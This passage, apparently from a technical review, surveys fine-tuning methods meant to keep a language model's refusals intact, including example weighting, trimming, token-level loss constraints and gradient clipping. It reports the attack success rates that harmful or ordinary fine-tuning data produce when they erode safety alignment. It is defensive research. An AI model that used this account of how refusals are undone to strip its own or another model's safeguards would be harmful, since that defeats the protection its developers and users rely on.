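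A procedure can drop examples or give them smaller weights. Dropping an example removes its influence completely but depends on a good choice of α. Down-weighting avoids a cut-off, but the small influences of many harmful examples can still add up.

### FLOW: weights from the starting loss

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, use soft weights and score each example once, with the starting model. Their method, FLOW, gives example i the weight

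wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ / τ)

where ℓᵢ is the mean loss over the answer's tokens and τ is the median of these losses across the dataset. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, one with twice the median gets 0.14, and one with five times the median gets 0.007. The rule comes from minimising the weighted average loss plus a penalty for concentrating the weight on a few examples. It behaves like a gradual form of trimming: at the start of training, the weighted loss wᵢℓᵢ is largest for an example at the median and shrinks towards zero as the loss grows.

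Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 395,000 maths problems, then tested it on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, and on three kinds of ability it already had. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The distance penalty, a standard alternative, adds to the loss the squared distance between the current and starting parameters.

| Training method | GSM8K maths | Common sense | Knowledge (MMLU) | Programming |
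|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| Distance penalty | 62.9 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 |
| FLOW | 62.6 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |

FLOW scored 0.8 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on maths, but its accuracy on the other three tests was 5.4 points higher on average. Results on Llama 3.2 3B were similar, with FLOW scoring 1.4 points lower on maths.

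This is a good trade, but much of FLOW's benefit may come from moving the parameters less rather than from picking out high-loss examples. The distance penalty treats every example alike and still kept 4.3 of those 5.4 points. Sanyal and colleagues also ran both FLOW and the penalty at half the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, because they chose the rate that gave each method its best maths score. They used one random seed.

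The FLOW experiments did not measure safety. Both models were base models, without the safety training that fine-tuning can undo. Good scores on general tests are not enough to show that FLOW would protect refusals, because Guo and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model lost many of its refusals but little of its general knowledge.

Sanyal and colleagues also analyse a linear model, and their result helps explain why down-weighting high-loss examples limits forgetting but also slows learning of whatever is new in the task. Examples that the starting model predicts badly carry the most information about how the new task differs from the old one, so giving them less weight slows learning mainly along the direction from the old solution to the new one.

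### Antibody: comparing the answer with a refusal

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, designed their method for providers whose customers may upload harmful examples. For each example, the current model scores the supplied answer yᵢ against a generic refusal yᵣ, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

rᵢ = log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p(yᵣ | xᵢ)

Antibody weights each example by exp(rᵢ/τ), normalized so that the weights in each batch sum to 1. The constant τ is 1 in its experiments. Since a negative log-probability is a loss, rᵢ is the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the answer. Antibody's rule is much like FLOW's, except that it first subtracts the loss on refusing the same request from the loss on the answer.

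That subtraction addresses a serious weakness of plain trimming. Suppose a difficult maths solution and a set of bomb-making instructions both have a loss of 60. Trimming treats them the same. An aligned model is very unlikely to refuse a maths problem, so a refusal might have a loss of 90 on the maths problem and only 10 on the bomb request. Subtracting 60 from each gives scores of 30 and −50, and nearly all the weight goes to the maths. The refusal is a simple safety reference, so Antibody's results are not evidence for an estimator that uses no information about safety.

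Antibody also needs a special alignment stage before any customer's data arrive. The provider trains the model on about 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The training teaches the model to refuse and flattens the loss on harmful answers, so that a small step in the harmful direction changes that loss little. A further term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. This stage took 5.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one hour for ordinary alignment. Fine-tuning with weighted examples then took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

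In the default setting, a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were openly harmful. The table shows the share of 699 harmful requests for which the model's answer was flagged as harmful, and the model's performance on the customer's task. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, task performance is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Model and task | ASR, ordinary | ASR, Antibody | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Antibody |
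|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, sentiment | 40.8% | 11.3% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

The protection is strong when the task is narrow and looks nothing like a harmful request. It is much weaker on AlpacaEval, where ordinary and harmful examples both pair an open-ended request with a helpful answer. The AlpacaEval result comes from a single run, but it matters for anyone building a general assistant.

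Nguyen and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and GSM8K. Flattening the harmful loss cut the ASR from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weights cut it by about two-thirds, to 4.4%, but also lowered accuracy on the maths task from 16.0% to 13.8%. Adding the further refusal training cut the ASR to 1.2%. The comparison doesn't show how well the weights work alone, because no row applies them to a model with ordinary alignment, so a provider that cannot repeat the alignment stage can't count on the figures in the table.

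The experiments also provide little evidence about damage from harmless data. With no harmful examples in the maths set, ordinary fine-tuning gave an ASR of only 2.1%, so there was almost no damage to prevent. Antibody's rule would probably miss damaging examples with harmless requests, because an aligned model is unlikely to refuse those requests and the examples would get high scores. The weights in each batch always sum to 1, so if every example in a batch is harmful, the model still trains on them at full strength.

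### High loss as a sign of harm

Unlike Antibody, plain trimming makes no comparison with a refusal, so it works only if harmful examples have higher losses than the examples the user wants to keep. Often they will not, because people fine-tune a model to produce text it would not otherwise write, and such text has a high loss. A company's product codes, house style or unusual report format may have a higher loss than a fluent harmful answer.

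*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of solutions to standard programming exercises under Llama 3 8B Instruct. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the mean loss per token. Human-written solutions averaged 4.83, while the model's own correct solutions averaged 1.16. Trimming or down-weighting high-loss examples would therefore favour the model's own solutions over the human ones, even though nothing in the human solutions was harmful.

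Fraser and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for trimming. The Llama-written answers, which did less damage, probably also had lower losses, so training on low-loss text may be safer. But replacing every answer lowers the loss across the whole dataset, so we can't infer from this result whether dropping only the 5% of examples with the highest loss would have helped.

The loss on harmful examples can also fall during training, so a rule that trims by current loss could exclude a harmful example in the first epoch and admit it in the third. *Panacea* (2025) reports an experiment in which 10% of the fine-tuning data were harmful. The loss on harmful data fell during training under all three methods compared, while the models became more harmful.

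Whether excluded harmful examples return may depend on how well the rule works at the start. In *Booster* (2024), training an aligned Llama-2 model on harmful examples sharply reduced their loss, but training it on harmless sentiment data did not. So if trimming excludes nearly all the harmful examples from the beginning, their loss may stay high enough to keep them out. If it lets some in, training on them could lower the loss on similar examples and bring more of them below the cut-off. General instruction data may be riskier than sentiment data, since training on it can itself make the model more willing to comply. Scoring examples only once, with the aligned model, prevents them from returning. Restarting each round from the aligned model, much as Shen and Sanghavi restarted their networks, should also reduce the risk.

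Harmless-looking examples are even harder to catch by trimming, because they may never have had a high loss. The damaging lists and arithmetic that He and colleagues found are text that an aligned model already writes easily. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) names direct responses as one possible source of damage in ordinary data, along with records of failed software tool use. Most aligned models would answer a harmless question directly anyway. Guan and colleagues chose their examples by gradient and answer length, which do not necessarily rank examples the same way as loss. Trimming therefore looks most plausible for openly harmful examples that got into a dataset by accident, and least plausible for ordinary data that weaken refusals.

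### Losing refusals through trimming

Developers often mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the fine-tuning data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many of these examples can make a model reject harmless requests. Trimming may cause a different problem by removing the refusals from the training data.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of Llama-3-8B on several kinds of answer to the same four harmful requests. A fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74, almost as high as an arbitrary fixed sentence at 7.09. Safe answers that discussed the specific request had a loss of 1.23. If 1.23 were also the median loss in a dataset, FLOW's rule would give the fixed refusal about a ninetieth of the weight of a safe answer that discussed the request, and trimming the highest-loss examples would probably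 remove the refusal.

Four requests are a small sample, and Llama-3-8B is a base model. Refusals should have lower loss under an aligned model, at least when they use its usual wording. But that wording can vary little. In the same study, about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". A refusal that starts with an apology could still have a high loss under that model.

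The simplest solution is to exempt the safety examples from trimming, since the developer who added them knows which they are. Writing refusals that respond to the request also helps, and these would be less likely to be trimmed than fixed refusals. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 60.6% of test requests after training on such refusals and then on 10,000 ordinary instructions, compared with 79.8% when the safety training used fixed refusals. Both rates are still high.

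### Signs in the training logs

None of these failures is visible in the average training loss, which can be very low precisely because the procedure has dropped the difficult examples. A useful log records each example's source, topic, loss under the aligned model and current loss, and whether the procedure kept it. The log should also include the attack success rate (ASR) at several checkpoints.

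| Failure | What the log would show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming drops what the user wants taught | The dropped examples share a topic or format that the task needs, and the loss on held-out examples of that kind barely falls | Lower α, or rank examples within each topic |
| Harmful examples return | Examples dropped in the first epoch fall below the cut-off later, and the ASR rises at about the same time | Score once with the aligned model |
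| Damaging examples have ordinary losses | The ASR rises although the dropped set hardly changes, and dropping random examples works just as well | Score examples against a safety reference |
| Trimming discards refusals | The procedure keeps a much smaller share of the safety examples than of the rest | Exempt the safety examples |

In practice, developers don't know in advance which examples are harmful, so the second failure is easy to miss. To detect it, a developer can set aside a few dozen known harmful requests with harmful answers, never train on them, and record their loss at every checkpoint. If the loss falls steadily, the model is becoming more likely to produce such answers. The developer should then read the training examples whose loss has recently fallen back below the cut-off. If those are harmless, the kept data are probably weakening the model's refusals, and changing α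 is unlikely to help.

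## Limiting the influence of single tokens

A rule that drops high-loss examples scores each answer as a whole, so it can miss a single token with a very high loss. Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, while each of the other 199 tokens has a loss of 0.3. The mean loss is 0.33, compared with 0.30 without the first token, so the rule would keep the example. Missing a high-loss first token matters because refusals seem to depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer.

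### Refusals and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings largely determine what follows. The base model, which has no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1%. They call this shallow safety alignment, because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens.

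Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions most at the first tokens of an answer. When a chat model was trained on 100 harmful examples, these tokens had by far the highest losses and the largest gradients. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four steps and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data showed a similar pattern. After ten steps, the ASR had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% on a dataset of database queries and to 22.1% on one of dialogue summaries. Full runs of more than 600 steps ended at 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the aligned model gives high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training answers begin directly with their content. Correcting this mismatch takes large updates, which may also disturb the probabilities of refusal openings. This is a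 hypothesis, and a learning rate that is too high in the first few steps could also explain the timing.

### Constraining the early tokens

To protect the openings, Qi, Panda and colleagues multiply the gradient of the token at position t by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ · log(p_aligned / p))

where p is the probability that the current model gives the token, p_aligned is the probability that the aligned model gave it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes the token more likely, the weight falls, and βₜ sets how quickly. If the token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

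Because every weight starts at 1, the constraint has no effect until fine-tuning has changed the model. They therefore added a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows how the constraint and the warm-up each affect the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
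|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 identity examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K maths | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On the openly harmful data, warm-up alone had no effect, and the constraint provided most of the protection. On the three ordinary datasets, warm-up alone protected nearly as well as the two combined and left task performance unchanged, whereas adding the constraint lowered maths accuracy from 41.6% to 37.4%. A practitioner with ordinary data should therefore try warm-up, which treats every token alike, before changing the loss.

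The choice of token positions matters too. With β = 2 on every token, the ASR after harmful fine-tuning was only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%.

### What later tests found

The constraint has done worse in later comparisons. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested it on newer models fine-tuned on 4,500 maths problems and 500 harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 78.5% with the constraint and 87.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 80.0% with the constraint and 94.5% without. The constrained Qwen model's maths accuracy ended at 56.0%, just below where it started, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. They trained with LoRA and a batch size of 2, whereas the original tests used batches of 64, which may explain part of the difference from the original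 results.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, also found that the early-token constraint gave only partial protection when a malicious user supplied the data. On a safety score where higher is better, ordinary fine-tuning got 3.3, the early-token constraint 51.5, and filtering the data with a guardrail model (a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe) 79.2. Their method, which scored 89.4, uses the guardrail model to assess the answer as it unfolds, then trains normally on the safe stretches and holds the model close to its original behaviour on the unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues regard the early-token constraint as a primitive version of this idea, with penalties fixed in advance at a few positions.

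They also point out that any rule about openings will miss training answers that begin with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions anyway. A model trained on such answers learns to do the same.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the largest shifts towards unsafe behaviour occur in the first few tokens. It also found large shifts at some later positions, including on tokens with no harmful meaning. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss improved safety but reduced task performance, partly because short answers often put the useful content first. The early tokens therefore seem to matter most, as the original study claimed, but protecting a fixed number of positions is too crude.

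### How hard one token pushes

A rule can instead set each token's weight from the probability that the current model gives it, with no information about safety or position. Language models compute a score zᵥ, called a logit, for every possible token v, and convert the logits into probabilities:

pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Let y be the token in the training data and p its probability. The loss is −log p = −z_y + log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). Differentiating it shows how hard a step of gradient descent pushes the logit of y upwards:

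−∂(−log p)/∂z_y = 1 − p

The target token's logit is pushed up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Every other logit is pushed down by its own probability, and these downward pushes also add up to 1 − p. A target token with a probability of 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.99.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss, limits a token's influence on the logits, much as Huber's regression method limits the effect of a residual. The gradient with respect to the target token's logit never exceeds 1 in size, however surprising the token. But the most surprising tokens always produce gradients close to this limit. The gradient for each parameter is also scaled by how strongly the logits depend on that parameter, and this factor has no fixed limit.

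Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced, multiplies each token's loss by p. The push becomes

p(1 − p)

When a token has probability p = 0.01, DFT reduces its push a hundredfold, from 0.99 to 0.0099. The push is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and shrinks towards zero for tokens the model finds either obvious or very unlikely. DFT treats unlikely tokens the way a redescending estimator in statistics treats distant data points, whose influence grows with distance at first and then falls back to zero.

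The training code has to treat the multiplier p as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise it would minimise −p log p, which falls as p approaches zero, so training would make any token with probability below about 0.37 even less likely.

The argument for DFT comes from reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to sampling answers from the model and rewarding only those that exactly match the training answer, with a reward of 1/p, which becomes very large for unlikely answers. DFT multiplies by p, so the reward is 1 for every match. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 18.0%. Wu and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, but not refusals.

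Shallow alignment gives some reason to expect DFT to help. When a harmful answer opens with "Sure", an aligned model gives that token a very low probability, so DFT would nearly ignore it early in training. The later tokens are much more probable after that opening, so DFT would train on them at close to normal strength. Training on the later tokens may do less damage, since the model's refusals depend mainly on the opening.

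### Why the protection fades

DFT recalculates p as the model changes, so its protection weakens as a token becomes more likely. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step raises the logit of one unlikely token by a tenth of the push and leaves the other logits alone. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the token's probability takes about 25 steps to rise from 1% to 10% and another 31 to reach 50%. Under DFT, the first stage takes about 950 steps, or 38 times as many, and the second takes about 130, or roughly four times as many.

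In a real model, other examples can speed up the slow early stage of learning a harmful answer. If many harmless answers teach the model to skip its usual opening, they may also make "Sure" more likely after a harmful request, and DFT would then train more strongly on the harmful examples. Trimming has a similar problem when harmful examples it had removed return to training. The early-token constraint works in the opposite direction, because each token starts with full influence on training and loses influence as it becomes more likely. A rule could also set the token weights before training from the aligned model's probabilities and keep them fixed, as FLOW does for whole examples.

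### Two objections to weighting by probability

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may give a token a low probability. The model may be unsure what comes next, or it may be almost certain of a different token, which the paper calls a confident conflict. The paper's method, EAFT, separates the two cases using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

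When a training token has a probability of 0.01, its EAFT weight depends on how the model distributes the rest. The weight is about 0.99 if the model spreads the rest evenly over 19 other tokens, and about 0.04 if it gives 0.98 to a single other token. DFT gives the training token a weight of 0.01 in both cases. At first, DFT therefore suppresses confident conflicts, like the one in the second case, even more strongly than EAFT does, although Diao and colleagues argue that methods based only on probability risk amplifying them. The better objection to DFT is that it also suppresses tokens about which the model is merely unsure, and these may be what the task needs to teach.

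Later in training, as the model learns the token, the token's DFT weight rises towards 1, while its EAFT weight falls back towards zero because the model has become certain again.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 maths problems and measured how much general ability each lost. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average score on three general tests fell by 4.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.0 with DFT, 2.0 with FLOW and 1.0 with EAFT. EAFT almost matched ordinary fine-tuning on maths, at 69.3 against 69.4, while DFT scored 63.5. On the other two models, DFT reduced general ability more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

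The EAFT experiments did not test refusals, though a refusal is a good example of a confident prediction. A harmful answer that begins "Sure" conflicts with the predicted refusal, so EAFT should give that token little weight. It should also give little weight to the opening of a blunt answer in ordinary data when the model confidently expects a polite one. But EAFT protects whatever the model is confident about. If a model already complies confidently with harmful requests, EAFT would also give little weight to the refusals that a developer adds to repair it.

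The second objection is that new behaviour often consists of unlikely tokens. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples that put the reasoning between special markers, a format the model rarely used. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 43.7% to 52.4%. With DFT, the model did not learn the format, and its accuracy fell to 38.1%.

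Their alternative, InfoSFT, gives most weight to tokens of middling probability:

w = p · max(0, log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p)))

0.93 is roughly the average probability that the measured models gave to the tokens of their own answers. Any token with a probability above 0.93 gets no weight. The table shows each method's weight multiplied by 1 − p, which is how strongly training pushes up the token's logit. The pattern within each column matters more than the column's overall scale, because the learning rate can compensate for the scale.

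| Token probability | Ordinary | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

InfoSFT is also redescending, but it gives a token with probability 0.01 about seven times the push that DFT does. Even so, the model trained with it did not learn the reasoning format well and reached 47.5%. Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest starting with ordinary fine-tuning to make the new tokens more likely, then switching to InfoSFT. This order is unattractive for safety because the ordinary fine-tuning happens just when refusals seem most vulnerable.

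They also question some of DFT's reported gains. DFT makes a model's output almost deterministic, which helps when a test samples answers at random, as the original tests did. When the models always chose their most likely token, DFT scored below ordinary fine-tuning on a standard maths test for two of the three models.

InfoSFT balanced learning a new task with keeping old abilities (programming, following instructions and mathematics) better than ordinary fine-tuning or DFT did. Like the EAFT experiments, this is evidence about forgetting, not safety.

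### Choosing tokens with two reference models

Li and colleagues did test safety. Their method, TOSS, trains two extra copies of the aligned model with LoRA, one on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the task. It then scores every token in the user's data:

score = loss under the task model − loss under the harmful model

A high score means the harmful model assigns the token a much higher probability than the task model does. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and leaves the top 10% out of the loss. The rest of each answer stays in the training data.

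They fine-tuned on 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones, and compared TOSS with several methods that work on whole examples. Of these, SEAL was the strongest overall on Llama-3. It learns to rank examples by safety and drops the worst. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained the ordinary way. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with its ASR on the harmful requests. TOSS-Pro retrains the harmful model on the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens.

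| Method | Wins, harmful requests | Wins, ordinary tasks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50% | 50% | 87.0% |
| Random 10% of tokens dropped | 65.0% | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| SEAL | 68.8% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 68.4% | 54.5% |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 68.9% | 43.6% |

Removing individual tokens seems to help. When Li and colleagues averaged the same scores over each example and dropped whole examples instead, the results were much worse. However, the win rates are a generous measure. TOSS wins 87.5% of the comparisons on harmful requests, yet the model still complies with more than half of those requests, according to a count based on refusal phrases. One reason may be that TOSS removed only a tenth of the tokens, although about a fifth of the examples were harmful.

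The method also depends on the quality of the harmful model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TOSS won 69% of the safety comparisons when the harmful model was trained on 1,300 examples, but only 44% when it was trained on 500, which is worse than doing nothing. With the 500-example model, two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised the win rate to 74%.

With harmless data, most of the safety advantage disappeared. On a mixture of ordinary instructions, identity examples and the damaging examples that He and colleagues identified, TOSS won 55.8% of the comparisons on the same harmful requests and SEAL won 55.6%. Dropping tokens at random won 65.0% in the main experiment, so results this close to 50% are weak evidence of protection.

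### Holding safety tokens in place

Wang and colleagues propose PACT, which keeps all the training tokens and adds a penalty for lowering the probability of words used in refusals. To find these words, they compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version on harmful requests and selected the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most through safety training. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "provide".

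Raising the logits of these tokens in the base model cut its ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of 50 random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the original tokens increased the ASR only to 41.5%. The tokens are evidently enough to produce refusals, but the evidence that safety depends on them is weaker, because blocking them had a small effect.

During fine-tuning, PACT compares the current model with the frozen aligned model at every position of the training answer. The objective is

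ordinary loss + 3 × (divergence from the aligned model over the 50 safety tokens)

where the divergence measures how differently the two models share out probability among those tokens, with more weight on the ones that safety training raised most. The aligned model is a poor guide if it has just read a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, because it too becomes less inclined to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the aligned model's predictions when it sees the answer so far but not the request, especially at early positions.

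The table gives the HarmBench ASR and the maths accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples.

| Model | ASR, ordinary | ASR, early-token constraint | ASR, PACT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
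| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

PACT protects all four models with little loss of task performance. Wang and colleagues also compared it with Safe LoRA, which confines the weight changes to directions linked to safety training. Safe LoRA did almost as well on Llama-3.1-8B, where its ASR was 9.0%, but its ASR was 57.0% on Gemma-2-9B.

Safety tokens account for only part of the method's effect. On a news classification task with 10% harmful data, a penalty over the whole vocabulary gave an ASR of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Hiding the request from the aligned reference model produced by far the largest drop, to 10.5%. For a developer adapting the method, the reference model's input therefore deserves at least as much attention as the list of tokens.

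The experiments provide little evidence about harmless data, because ordinary fine-tuning on the news task without harmful examples raised the ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT gave an ASR of 6.0% and lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. For data that contain nothing openly harmful, there is better evidence for a learning-rate warm-up than for either PACT or TOSS, at least on Llama-2.

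## Clipping each example's gradient

Per-example clipping limits the length of each example's whole gradient, so no example can contribute more than a fixed amount to a training step. Cross-entropy by itself limits only each token's gradient with respect to the model's logits. There appears to be no published test of whether per-example clipping preserves refusals. The nearest evidence comes from research on privacy and poisoned training data, which also tries to limit the influence of single examples, and from experiments with simpler ways of making a model change less.

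### Clipping examples and clipping batches

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of every example in the batch.
2. Multiply it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where C is the threshold. This leaves a gradient shorter than C alone and shrinks a longer one to length C.
3. Average the results.
4. Move the parameters against the average.

As a formula, the step is

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

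Many training scripts already have a setting called gradient clipping, but it usually applies to the average, after the examples have been combined. Whole-batch clipping of this kind shortens the step and leaves each example's share of it unchanged. Suppose a batch of 20 has one outlier with a gradient of length 100, while the other 19 gradients have length 1 and all point in one direction, at right angles to the outlier. With C = 1, the average has these two components:

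| Method | Outlier | Other 19 together |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| Whole-batch clipping | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Whole-batch clipping reduces the damage the outlier can do in this step, but it also removes four-fifths of the useful signal, and the outlier's contribution is still five times that of all the other examples combined.

In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) compared whole-batch and per-example clipping on an image classifier, AlexNet. Test accuracy was 58.0% without clipping, 58.8% with whole-batch clipping and 64.6% with per-example clipping. Whole-batch clipping took effect in only about 0.13% of the steps. They suggest that a few examples with very large gradients had been slowing training down, and that per-example clipping limited their influence.

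They also prove that clipping gives a good estimate of the average gradient even when extreme gradients are so common that the variance is infinite. If the average of ‖g‖ᵖ is at most σᵖ for some p between 1 and 2, the clipped average over n examples has an expected squared error of at most

8σ² n^(−2(p−1)/p)

For p = 2 this is 8σ²/n, which shrinks as the batch grows, at the same rate as the error of an ordinary average. The proof uses a threshold that rises from one example to the next within a batch, but a constant threshold seemed to work better in practice.

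This result is useful for training, but it does not show that safety is preserved. The extreme gradients in the theorem are genuine draws from the data, and the estimator is designed to recover the true average gradient despite them. That average includes any generic drift.

### Choosing the threshold

A sensible C depends on the model, the trainable parameters and how the code computes the loss. The AlexNet experiment used 45 for single examples and 15 for whole batches. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), which describes a language model for the SwiftKey phone keyboard, thresholds below 0.001 hurt training and thresholds above 0.1 brought little further benefit. Copying a threshold from another project is therefore risky. Reusing a whole-batch threshold is also risky, because a single example's gradient is usually longer than the batch average, in which gradients partly cancel.

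It is safer to measure the gradient lengths of a few hundred examples and set C at a quantile of those lengths. Setting C at the 90th percentile clips one example in ten, while setting it at the median clips half. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier methods that set the threshold this way and keep adjusting it during training. A fixed threshold that clips a tenth of the examples at the start may clip almost none later, once the model has learnt the data and the gradients have shrunk.

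A quantile also has a breakdown point. If more than 5% of the examples are contaminated and have very long gradients, the 95th percentile falls among the contaminated examples, and clipping leaves many of them untouched. The median withstands contamination of up to half the examples, but clipping at the median also affects many ordinary examples. Measuring gradient lengths on trusted data avoids this trade-off, provided that the data resemble the task.

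It also helps to read some of the examples above the threshold. When the code averages the loss over an answer's tokens, many of these examples will probably have very short answers. Guan and colleagues found such answers at the top of their ranking by gradient length.

### How far contaminated examples can push

Suppose 20 of 2,000 examples are contaminated, and training runs for three epochs with batches of 20. Under plain gradient descent, each appearance of a contaminated example moves the parameters by at most ηC/20. The 20 examples appear 60 times altogether, so their combined push is at most

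60 × ηC/20 = 3ηC

With whole-batch clipping at the same C, they could dominate up to 60 separate steps and push the parameters by nearly 60ηC.

The other 1,980 examples appear 5,940 times and can push the parameters by up to 297ηC. Most of that push should go towards learning the task, but a small part could do as much damage as the contaminated examples. If every clipped gradient has length C and the contaminated ones point straight along the unsafe direction, the two groups do equal damage when the ordinary gradients have an average cosine of 3/297, or about 0.01, with that direction. For comparison, He and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.05 between the gradients of harmless lists and those of harmful examples.

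Clipping can't remove this lean, and lowering C doesn't help much. Once C is below the length of every gradient in the dataset, lowering it further shrinks both totals by the same factor, as a lower learning rate would, so their ratio stays at 1 to 99.

The limit of 3ηC also covers only the contaminated examples' direct effect on the parameters. By changing the parameters, these examples can also alter the gradients that ordinary examples produce later. Refusals sometimes collapse suddenly once the parameters have moved far enough, so a small change near that point could affect refusals more than its size suggests.

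### What Adam and LoRA change

The bound does not survive AdamW, which keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, then moves the parameter by roughly

η · m/√v

If clipping makes every gradient ten times shorter, m and √v both become ten times smaller, so the step hardly changes. Clipping still changes the relative weight of examples within a batch, but C no longer limits how far the parameters move.

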